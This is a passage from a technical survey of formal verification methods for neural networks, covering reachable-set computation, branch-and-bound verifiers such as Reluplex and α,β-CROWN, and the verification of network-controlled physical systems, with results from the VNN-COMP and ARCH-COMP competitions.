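Splitting was used before star sets. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) proved that if the input set of a ReLU network is a union of polyhedra, so is the output set of every layer, and computed these sets layer by layer. *NNV* (2020), which describes the tool that now implements star sets, explains that they are much faster than ordinary polyhedra because affine maps and cuts are simpler on star sets.

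In the worst case, a network with N neurons needs 2ᴺ stars. It usually needs far fewer, because many neurons have inputs whose sign is already fixed and many combinations of signs are impossible. For one network with 300 neurons, the analysis produced 421 stars. When Tran and colleagues checked a property that this network violates, 60 of the stars contained unsafe outputs, and they used these stars to compute the full set of inputs that lead to unsafe outputs in about a second.

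An approximate version keeps a single star. For each undecided neuron, it adds one variable for h and three inequalities: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line. These enclose the ReLU in a triangle, whereas CROWN uses only one of the two lower lines at a time. In the example, this again gives [0, 3]. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both z values are 1, and the triangles allow each h to reach 1.5, although its true value is 1. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) also describes a relaxed version, in which the user can allow a larger over-approximation.

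Tran and colleagues compared these methods on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The results below are for 17 pairs of a network and a safety property, and the property holds in every pair. DeepPoly, like CROWN, uses one lower and one upper line for each neuron.

| Method | Proved safe | Time for each |
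|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 5 of 17 | 0.05 to 0.1 seconds |
| DeepPoly | 6 of 17 | 5 to 6 seconds |
| Approximate star | 14 of 17 | 6 to 14 seconds |
| Exact star | 17 of 17 | 6 seconds to 25 minutes |

The second lower line made a large difference here, since the approximate star proved more than twice as many cases as DeepPoly in about the same time. But the times are not a fair measure of DeepPoly's speed, because Tran and colleagues reimplemented it in their own tool, where it solves linear programs to find each neuron's range. CROWN's backward substitution does not need linear programs. The exact method also ran on 90 processor cores, while the approximate methods ran on one each. On the network with 421 stars, the exact method took 790 seconds with one core and 80 seconds with ten.

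The exact method does not scale to much larger networks. On five image classifiers with 140 to 4,000 neurons, Tran and colleagues looked for the largest change to an image that could not alter the predicted digit. The exact method ran out of memory on the smallest network and took more than an hour on each of the other four. Star sets are still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the NNV team chooses between exact and approximate stars based on problem size, and that the tool now also handles video and graph neural networks.

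### Sigmoid, tanh and attention

Some networks use smooth, S-shaped activation functions such as the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1, or tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. Because these functions are curved, knowing the sign of z no longer makes the linear bounds on a neuron exact, and an exact method cannot split the set into finitely many flat pieces. Linear bounds still work. To the right of 0, both functions bend downward, so a tangent lies above the curve and the straight line between the curve's endpoints lies below it. To the left of 0, the tangent lies below the curve and the straight line lies above it. If z can have either sign, CROWN draws a line from each endpoint that is tangent to the curve on the other side of 0. Zhang and colleagues found that such networks took only about 20% longer to bound than ReLU networks.

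Attention layers, which language models use to combine information from different words, cause another difficulty because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. A product of two variables is not linear, but it has linear bounds. If p ≥ l and q ≥ m, then (p − l)(q − m) ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives

pq ≥ mp + lq − lm

The layer also uses exponentials and divisions, which need similar bounds. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduces auto_LiRPA, a library that automatically combines the bounds for individual operations. It can therefore analyse many kinds of networks, including Transformers, which contain attention layers, without a new derivation for each. In one experiment, the inputs were all the versions of a sentence made by replacing words with synonyms. The bounds are sound, but every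 product and exponential adds some error.

### Quadratic constraints

A more recent approach uses curved bounds instead of straight ones. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, note that three inequalities describe a ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(z − h) ≥ 0

The first two constraints make h(z − h) zero or negative, and the third makes it zero or positive. It must therefore be 0, so h is either 0 or z.

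For the two-neuron network, we can combine these inequalities by hand. The third one gives h₁² ≤ h₁z₁ and h₂² ≤ h₂z₂. Adding the two and writing d for h₁ − h₂ gives

(y² + d²)/2 ≤ x₁y + x₂d

Here x₁y is at most y, and x₂d is at most (1 + d²)/2. This leaves y² ≤ 2y + 1, so y is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The linear bounds gave 3, and the true maximum is 2. Some error remains because adding the inequalities allows a violation of one to cancel slack in the other.

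For larger networks, Khalife and colleagues combine the inequalities with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. They also add constraints that link up to ten ReLUs at a time, and calculate tighter ranges for the hidden neurons. They tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks by measuring the average width of the range that each tool computed for the first output:

| Method | Average width |
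|---|---|
| Quadratic constraints, all improvements | 93 |
| Quadratic constraints, each ReLU separately | 182 |
| Approximate star (NNV) | 332 |
| α-CROWN | 373 |
| Zonotope (CORA) | 5,242 |

However, the running time is much longer. With all improvements, each upper or lower bound took about 258 seconds, not counting the time to tighten the hidden ranges. A network with five outputs needs ten such bounds, or about 43 minutes. α-CROWN took about 3 seconds for a whole network, though on different hardware.

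Tanh has no exact description of this kind, so Khalife and colleagues fit quadratic inequalities to sample points and then prove that they hold over the whole range. They tested 27 network architectures, with 100 randomly generated networks for each. The approximate star's ranges were 36% to 104% wider than those from the quadratic constraints, and the zonotope's were 10% to 36% wider. α-CROWN's ranges were 8% narrower on average than those from the quadratic constraints with 16 neurons per layer, but always wider with 64, by up to 27%.

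The quadratic method can also make a faster method more precise. When Khalife and colleagues gave α-CROWN the tighter ranges that the quadratic method had computed for the hidden neurons of the ACAS Xu networks, α-CROWN's output ranges became about a third narrower.

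## Deciding whether a network can produce an unsafe output

The bounds in the previous section often leave the question open. For the two-neuron network, linear bounds prove that y is at most 3, but they do not show whether y can exceed 2.5. A complete verifier has to settle such cases. Many tools work in this order:

1. Write the property as a region X of inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs.
2. Search X for a counterexample with a gradient attack.
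3. Compute a cheap bound on the outputs. If it excludes U, answer "safe".
4. Otherwise, split the problem into cases and bound each one, splitting again where necessary, until every case is settled.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes steps 2 to 4 in α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier built on the linear bounds of CROWN and α-CROWN.

### Writing the property

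For the claim y ≤ 2.5, X is the square where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and U is the set of outputs above 2.5.

Local robustness means that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's decision. Suppose an image classifier assigns an image p to class k because yₖ is the highest score, and each pixel may change by at most ε. Then

X: pᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ pᵢ + ε for every pixel i
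U: yⱼ ≥ yₖ for at least one other class j

With ten classes, U combines nine conditions, and the verifier has to rule out each of them.

A rule of the form "if these inputs, then not this output" is just as easy to write. X is the "if" part, and U contains the outputs that amount to the forbidden decision. If the network chooses the lowest of five scores and must not choose the first, U is

y₁ ≤ y₂, y₁ ≤ y₃, y₁ ≤ y₄ and y₁ ≤ y₅

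Most tools read properties in a format called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexamples to a property, so "unsat" means that the property holds and "sat" means that the tool has found a violation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* explains that the first version of the format could not express some properties, such as those that compare two runs of a network. One example is monotonicity, the requirement that a larger input never produces a smaller output. Users worked around some of these limits by changing the network. For instance, one group added connections that copy the inputs to the last layer, to compare an output with a linear function of the inputs. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks in one property.

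### Searching for a counterexample

A gradient attack starts at a random point in X and calculates how the output would change if each input changed slightly. It takes a small step in the direction that brings the output closer to U, returns to the nearest point in X if the step left X, and repeats.

In the example, the attack changes the input to increase y. At (0.2, 0.1) both neurons are on, so y = 2x₁, and the attack raises x₁ until it reaches 1, where y = 2. At (−0.5, 0) both neurons are off, so small changes to the input don't affect y and the attack doesn't move. Tools usually restart from many points for this reason. No starting point leads to an output above 2.5, but as with ordinary testing, failing to find such an output doesn't prove that none exists.

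The attack and the fast bound together settle many problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in VNN-COMP 2026, stops after these two steps. On a set of 186 problems about aircraft collision avoidance, it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. The property was therefore true in most of the problems that needed splitting.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce an unsafe output is NP-complete. A "yes" is easy to check by running the network on the counterexample. The paper proves that finding the answer is as hard as any problem in NP by turning a Boolean formula into a network.

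The formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once, which is a well-known NP-complete problem. The network represents the formula as follows:

- Each variable is an input, with 0 for false and 1 for true. "Not c" becomes 1 − c.
- A clause with terms p, q and r becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r). This is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
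- The output y₁ is the sum of the clauses. With n clauses, it equals n exactly when all of them are true.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and setting all of them to 0.5 would make every clause equal to 1. We can exclude such values with a second output, y₂, the sum of x − max(0, 2x − 1) over all the inputs. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. We define an output as unsafe when y₁ = n and y₂ = 0, so the network can produce an unsafe output exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Katz and colleagues use a different expression that permits x = 0.5, but the theorem still holds with the one given here.

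A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, and no known algorithm can do that. In practice, verifiers depend on most problems being easier than the worst case.

### Splitting on neurons

Branch and bound picks an undecided neuron and splits it into the same two cases as an exact star set: on (z ≥ 0 and h = z) or off (z ≤ 0 and h = 0). It then computes a new linear bound for each case and splits again only where that bound is too loose. This proves y ≤ 2.5 in the example:

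| Case | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | Split on h₁ |
| h₁ off | (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 2 | Settled |
| h₁ on | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 3 | Split on h₂ |
| h₁ on, h₂ off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | Settled |
| h₁ on, h₂ on | 2x₁ ≤ 2 | Settled |

Three settled cases are enough, even though two neurons have four on/off combinations. As with star sets, the number of cases can grow exponentially, so the method is practical only if the bounds settle most cases after a few splits.

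The bounds in this table use the new formula for h but ignore the condition on z, which excludes part of the square. Ignoring the condition does no harm here, but it can prevent a proof. Suppose we want to show that y is never negative. When both neurons are on, y = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2 in the full square. No neurons are left to split, so the verifier could not finish the proof.

β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds the missing conditions to the bound. Because z₁ and z₂ cannot be negative in this case, subtracting a positive multiple of either one can only lower the result. For any β₁ and β₂ of at least 0,

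y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the right-hand side is 0, so y is never negative. Every choice of β gives a correct bound, so the tool can optimise β along with the slopes of the lines. Once every neuron is either on or off, the best β gives the exact minimum, so branch and bound with these conditions is complete.

### Mixed-integer programming

We can also leave the splitting to a general solver. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided neuron with bounds l < 0 < u gets one extra variable b, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

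h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ub, h ≤ z − l(1 − b)

If b = 1, the second and fourth constraints give h = z. If b = 0, the first and third give h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The affine layers and the property are already linear, so they need no extra variables.

The solver first lets each b take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then describe exactly the triangle that an approximate star set uses, and the maximum of y in the example is again 3. The solver next fixes some of the b variables at 0 or 1, so it also uses branch and bound.

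Tight values of l and u are important. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so at z = 0 the relaxed constraints allow h up to 1. If we used l = −1,000 and u = 1,000 to be safe, they would allow h up to 500. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes tight bounds with α-CROWN, then passes them to a mixed-integer solver.

Katz and colleagues tested the commercial solver Gurobi on eight simple problems, with a limit of four hours for each. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. It failed whenever it had to split cases. Katz and colleagues used one very large constant for all neurons, and the resulting loose constraints may have contributed to these failures.

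### Reluplex

Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues introduced, solved all eight problems in 2 to 93 seconds each. It extends the simplex method for linear programs, which repeatedly adjusts variables that are outside their permitted ranges. Reluplex also lets a neuron's z and h disagree for a while and repairs them later. To find out whether y can be 1.5 or more in the example, it could proceed like this, with every variable starting at 0:

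1. y is too low, so raise it to 1.5. This requires h₁ = 1.5 if h₂ stays at 0.
2. Now h₁ does not match z₁, which is still 0. Raise z₁ to 1.5 by setting x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5.
3. This makes z₂ = 0.5, but h₂ is still 0. Raise h₂ to 0.5, which makes y = 2.
4. All the conditions now hold, so the input (1, 0.5) shows that y can be at least 1.5.

This search needed no splits. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times, and it tightens the bounds on all variables as it searches. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, the tighter bounds determined whether each remaining neuron was active or inactive.

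### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks from the previous section. ACAS Xu is meant for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looked up advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The networks are an experimental replacement for the table and need less than three megabytes in total.

There are 45 networks because two of the system's seven inputs select which one to use: the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. The selected network takes the other five inputs and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

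One property says that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In numbers, X is

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft | −0.06 to 0.06 radians from straight ahead |
| Difference in heading | At least 3.10 radians, where π means opposite directions |
| Own speed | At least 980 feet per second |
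| Other aircraft's speed | At least 960 feet per second |

An output is unsafe if "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks to which this property applied can produce an unsafe output in the input region tested. The proofs took 7.8 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per network. However, that region is very specific. At these speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second, so the proofs do not cover advice given earlier, when there is still time to turn.

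Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, each on one or more networks, for a total of 171 problems. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on five. The 166 that finished took about ten days of computing time. Thirty-five of the counterexamples violated a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The group later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The other counterexample revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

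They also tested local robustness at five points. The time this took depended heavily on how much the inputs could change. For one of the points, a proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when it could change by up to 0.1.

VNN-COMP 2026 used the same networks and properties but checked the first four properties on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. Three tools solved all 186 within the 116-second limit per problem, including the five that Reluplex had not solved. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) reports proving all 139 true properties in 150 seconds, or about one second each. Reluplex's 130 proofs took an average of 97 minutes each. Part of the speedup comes from running the newer tool on a graphics processor.

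### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also split the input region. In the example, we can cut the square into strips by the value of x₁ and recompute l, u and the linear bound for each strip:

| Range of x₁ | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1.33 |
| 0 to 1 | 2.67, so split again |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 |

Three strips are enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. If we had cut along x₂ first, both halves would have had a bound of 2.67, and we would have needed more splits.

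Input splitting works well when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, where five inputs feed 300 neurons. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of one of them hardly changes the bounds, so tools for verifying image classifiers usually split on neurons instead.

Input splitting can also go on forever if the claimed bound equals the true maximum. The neuron splits above prove both y ≤ 2.5 and y ≤ 2. Input splits cannot prove y ≤ 2, because any box that contains the corner (1, 1) has a computed bound slightly above 2, however small the box is.

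### Clip-and-Verify

When a bound fails to prove the claim for a whole region, most tools discard the bound and split the region. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the same bound often proves the claim for part of the region, which the tool can then remove.

In the example, the first bound is y ≤ x₁ + 2. This is at most 2.5 wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5, so only the strip with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 remains to be checked. The bound for that strip is 2.4, which completes the proof without any splits.

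Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because it always leaves a box, even if the remaining region has a slanted edge. Complete clipping keeps the exact edge and uses it to tighten the ranges of selected hidden neurons. It removes more cases but takes longer for each one. Both methods also work with neuron splits, because conditions such as z₁ ≥ 0 restrict the inputs too. They compared both methods with α,β-CROWN on three benchmarks that use input splitting:

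| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 142 million cases, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Networks used in databases and video streaming | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% on the first benchmark but reduced the running time by only about a quarter. On the third, it nearly doubled the running time. The times without clipping may come from different hardware, so comparing the number of cases is more reliable.

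The benefit of clipping was clearer on harder problems. For one drone controller, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days, while complete clipping took 22 hours. For the same kind of drone with a larger region to verify, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours. The gains were smaller for image classifiers. On one set of 200 problems, clipping raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 when added to β-CROWN, and from 121 to 131 when added to a stronger version.

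### Lookahead branching

The order of neuron splits also matters. A good first split can determine the states of many other neurons, while a poor one leaves two problems nearly as hard as the original. Most rules for choosing a neuron use quick estimates, but lookahead branching tries several candidates first.

In one version, Davis and colleagues select ten candidate neurons. For each of them, the tool splits on the neuron, updates the bounds, splits once more and counts how many neurons this decides. If one branch decides a neurons and the other b, the score is

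ab / (a + b + 1)

The formula gives higher scores to balanced splits because the verifier has to settle both branches. A split that decides 9 in one branch and 1 in the other scores about 0.8, while one that decides 5 in each scores about 2.3. Since lookahead takes time, the tool uses it only for the first five levels of splits. Lookahead increased the time on one easy problem from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, but reduced it on a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

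Davis and colleagues report that lookahead lets verifiers solve up to 57% more problems. This figure comes from one benchmark of 235 problems, where the verifier Marabou solved 30 without lookahead and 47 with lookahead for the first five levels. When they used it for the first one, four, six or eight levels, Marabou solved 36. On the other benchmarks, the changes ranged from three fewer problems solved to twelve more.

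In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved at most one extra problem per benchmark, but it made proofs that needed splitting 15% to 24% faster on average. Lookahead had less room to help because α,β-CROWN's usual rule already tries each candidate one split ahead.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. Suppose a neuron's z always lies between 1 and 3, so that its output is simply z. A different network could compute the same value as

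2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z)

This replaces one decided neuron with two undecided ones. The Relusplitter benchmark uses this kind of rewriting to make verification problems harder without changing what the network does.

Certified training can make a network easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training examples. Certified training also considers a region around each example. It computes bounds on the scores over this region, often with simple intervals, and assumes the worst combination they allow, in which the correct class gets its lowest score and every other class its highest. It then adjusts the weights to make the correct class score highest even in this case. The resulting network tends to have tighter bounds, so verifying it takes fewer splits.

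Training this way lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The VNN-COMP 2026 report gives results for six image classifiers trained this way, including the four below. In the first column, 2/255 means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 2. α,β-CROWN had a time limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Ran out of time |
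|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Training for changes of up to 8 instead of 2 reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 26 percentage points. The report includes no version of these networks trained only for accuracy, so it does not show the full loss of accuracy. Other networks trained that way, many of them larger, classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

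The wide network classifies more images correctly than the narrower one, but the verifier proved it robust on fewer images. It may still be just as robust, because the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many images as it did for the narrower one.

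## Checking a neural network that controls a physical system

If a network steers a car or a drone, its output affects its own next input, so a bad state may appear only after many rounds. Together, the network and the system it controls, called the plant, form a closed loop. In most designs the network reads the state x once per control period and computes a command u. The command stays fixed for the rest of the period while the plant moves according to

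ẋ = f(x, u)

where ẋ is the rate at which x changes. Then the network reads the new state and the cycle repeats.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruise-control system in which a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and for the next five seconds the gap must stay above 10 + 1.4v metres, where v is the controlled car's speed. A proof must cover all 50 control periods and every initial gap between 79 and 100 metres.

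### One control period at a time

Most tools for closed loops use a version of forward search:

1. Start with a set X that contains every initial state.
2. Enclose all the commands that the network can give for states in X, for example with zonotopes or linear bounds.
3. Enclose all the states that the plant can pass through during the period, given X and these commands.
4. If this enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, stop without a verdict or try again with more precision.
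5. Otherwise, replace X with an enclosure of the states at the end of the period. Go back to 2 until the time limit.

Step 3 has to cover the whole period, because the plant could enter an unsafe region and leave it again between two readings.

The equations of most plants have no exact solution that a tool could use for step 3. Many tools use Taylor models instead, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that contains the error. Suppose the plant follows ẋ = −x and starts at x₀, somewhere between 0 and 1. For any time t up to 0.1, a Taylor model of its state is

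x₀(1 − t + t²/2) + [−0.00017, 0]

The polynomial describes how the later state depends on x₀, and the interval bounds the omitted terms. For a pendulum or an aircraft, the polynomial also contains products and powers of several state variables.

The tools differ in how they combine the analyses of the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach inserts CROWN's linear bounds for the network into a Taylor model of the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant but encloses the network's output with zonotopes, while CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. Researchers are still developing new representations, as in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026).

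### How the error accumulates

Each enclosure is the starting point for the next, so a small error can grow from period to period. Consider a plant that moves by u in each period, so that x⁺ = x + u, where x⁺ is the next state. The controller gives u = −0.5x, and x starts between 0 and 1. The true set halves at every step. If a tool computes a range for x and a range for u and then adds them as if they were independent, it gets the following:

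| Step | True range of x | Computed range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 | −1 to 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.125 | −1.625 to 1.75 | 3.375 |

The first step allows x = 1 together with u = 0, although the controller gives u = 0 only when x = 0. After ten steps, the computed range is about 58 wide, while the true range is about 0.001 wide.

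The remedy is to keep u as a function of x. Substituting −0.5x for u gives x⁺ = 0.5x, which is exact. For a real network we would only have linear bounds, such as

−0.5x − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.1

The next state then lies between 0.5x − 0.1 and 0.5x + 0.1. The width goes from 1 to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, and approaches 0.4 instead of growing without limit.

When the system has several state variables, the shape of the enclosure can also cause errors. Suppose the plant rotates the state by 45 degrees in each period. A square becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight periods the true set is back where it started, but a tool that draws a new box each time ends with a box 16 times as wide as the original square.

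A tool can avoid some of these boxes by analysing several steps as a single problem. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) call this symbolic analysis, and they call drawing a box after every step concrete analysis. The combined problem grows with each added step, so for a system analysed over 50 steps, they combine at most ten at a time.

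Splitting the initial set also helps. If we cut the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal pieces and again treat x and u as independent, the pieces together cover a width of 0.45 after three steps instead of 3.375. But each piece still widens by 50% at every step, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cutting the range of each of 12 variables in half gives 4,096 pieces.

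### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems. In 2026 its category for neural network control compared CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax on 12 benchmarks. The organisers ran all four tools on the same hardware and did not rank them.

**VerticalCAS** is a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu. Every second, it gives a pilot one of nine pieces of advice, such as "do not climb", and its previous advice determines which network it uses. In the benchmark, the aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending. The altitude difference must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps. The pilot can follow most advice with any of several accelerations, so the tools checked two simplified pilots, one who always chooses the middle acceleration and one who always chooses the acceleration that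 brings the aircraft closer together.

| Initial climb rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 feet per second | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| −22.5 | Proved safe | Violated |
| −25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| −28.5 | Violated | Violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases and took less than half a second for each. JuliaReach tried only the middle acceleration and got the same results. The full requirement covers every possible choice by the pilot, so it fails at the three faster rates of descent. Whether it holds at −19.5 is still unknown, because the acceleration that looks worst now may lead to better advice a second later. The aircraft start 25 seconds apart horizontally and the requirement covers only the first ten seconds, so a violation does not mean that they nearly collide.

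**The navigation task** tests whether training can make a controller easier to verify. A robot has to drive around an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. Sasaki and colleagues provide two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The first comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. For the second, training updated the weights using whole sets of possible states instead of single points, much like certified training for image classifiers. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the first controller, but only 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach cut the initial set into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second.

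**Spacecraft docking** remains unsolved. The closer the spacecraft is to its target, the more slowly it must move:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205 × distance

This must hold for 40 seconds. CORA's simulated runs appeared stable, but its reachable set grew so much that CORA could not give an answer after 95 seconds of computation. JuliaReach also failed, but it proved safety when the initial velocities were limited to half their range. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The initial set also leaves very little room for error, because at its nearest corner the limit is about 0.403 and the fastest initial speed is about 0.396.

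The tools' strengths vary widely between problems. The times below are for successful proofs:

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Navigation, set-based training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | No proof | No result listed |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | No proof | 67 s | 825 s | No result listed |
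| Quadrotor drone | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof | No result listed |
| Spacecraft docking | No proof | No result listed | No proof | No result listed |

CORA verified the drone about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, which split the initial set into 1,024 pieces. CROWN-Reach found a proof for the double pendulum, but CORA did not.

Immrax's results are not directly comparable, because it assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of once per period. This can reverse the result, which depends on how the model defines a step, as it did with the locks. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement, while immrax found a run that violates it.

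Frequent control steps also make verification harder. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 steps. CORA verified this controller only after the initial range of each of the four variables was reduced to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, making them far smaller than some networks that tools can analyse in isolation. The benchmarks and nearly all the verdicts were the same as in 2025. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster. For instance, its time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

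### Searching backward from the bad states

If disturbances affect the plant, a backward search can compute two different sets. Suppose x⁺ = 0.5x + e, where e is a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is 0.5 to 1. States from 0.8 to 2.2 *may* reach the target in one step, because some disturbance takes them there. Only states from 1.2 to 1.8 *must* reach it whatever the disturbance.

An over-approximation of the "may" set is enough to prove that the system avoids a bad region. To prove that the system reaches a goal, we have to under-approximate the "must" set, because the system could miss the goal if it started from a wrongly included state.

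Working backward through a network is difficult because many inputs can give the same output. For example, a ReLU returns 0 for every negative input. Akinwande and colleagues therefore encode the network and enclosures of the plant's equations as a mixed-integer program. A solver then finds the lowest and highest value of each state variable from which a step can lead into the target. These bounds form a box. The first box is loose because the enclosures have to cover the system's whole operating range, so the method uses that box as the new range, recomputes the enclosures and repeats. For a rotating rigid body with six state variables, the final box was about 200 times smaller in volume than the first. It was also about 3,000 times smaller than the box from HyBReach-MILP, an earlier tool, and took less time to compute.

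Their strategy, FaBRIC, combines both directions. It searches forward for most of the steps and backward for the rest. The system avoids the bad region if none of the forward sets overlaps it and the last forward set does not overlap any of the backward "may" sets. The total times below are for proving both that the system avoids the bad region and that it reaches its goal:

| System | Forward only | FaBRIC |
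|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 2 to 3 s | 17 to 26 s |
| Simple car model | 1,158 to 2,928 s | 521 to 793 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 5,823 to 7,223 s | 10,808 to 14,841 s |

Each range covers three sizes of network. For the car, FaBRIC was two to four times faster, although it searched backward for only three of the 50 steps. For the rigid body, it was faster at proving the avoidance requirement alone, but slower overall because a single forward run settles both requirements. Akinwande and colleagues chose the split between forward and backward search by hand, and leave finding the best split to future work.

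### Controllers with memory

A recurrent network keeps some of its internal values from one step to the next, so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. These stored values are part of the closed loop's state. One way to analyse such a network is to unroll it into an ordinary network with a copy of each layer for every step, but the unrolled network quickly becomes very large.

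*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* avoids unrolling by computing the set of all pairs (x₁, xₜ), where x₁ is an initial state and xₜ is the state it leads to at step t. Restricting x₁ to the initial set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting xₜ to the unsafe set gives the initial states that lead to unsafe states.

Hybrid zonotopes represent these pairs exactly, with one binary variable for each undecided ReLU. To save time, the user can limit the number of these variables. The method then keeps the exact graph for the ReLUs with the largest triangles and uses the triangle for the others. For a neuron with bounds l and u, the triangle's area is −lu/2.

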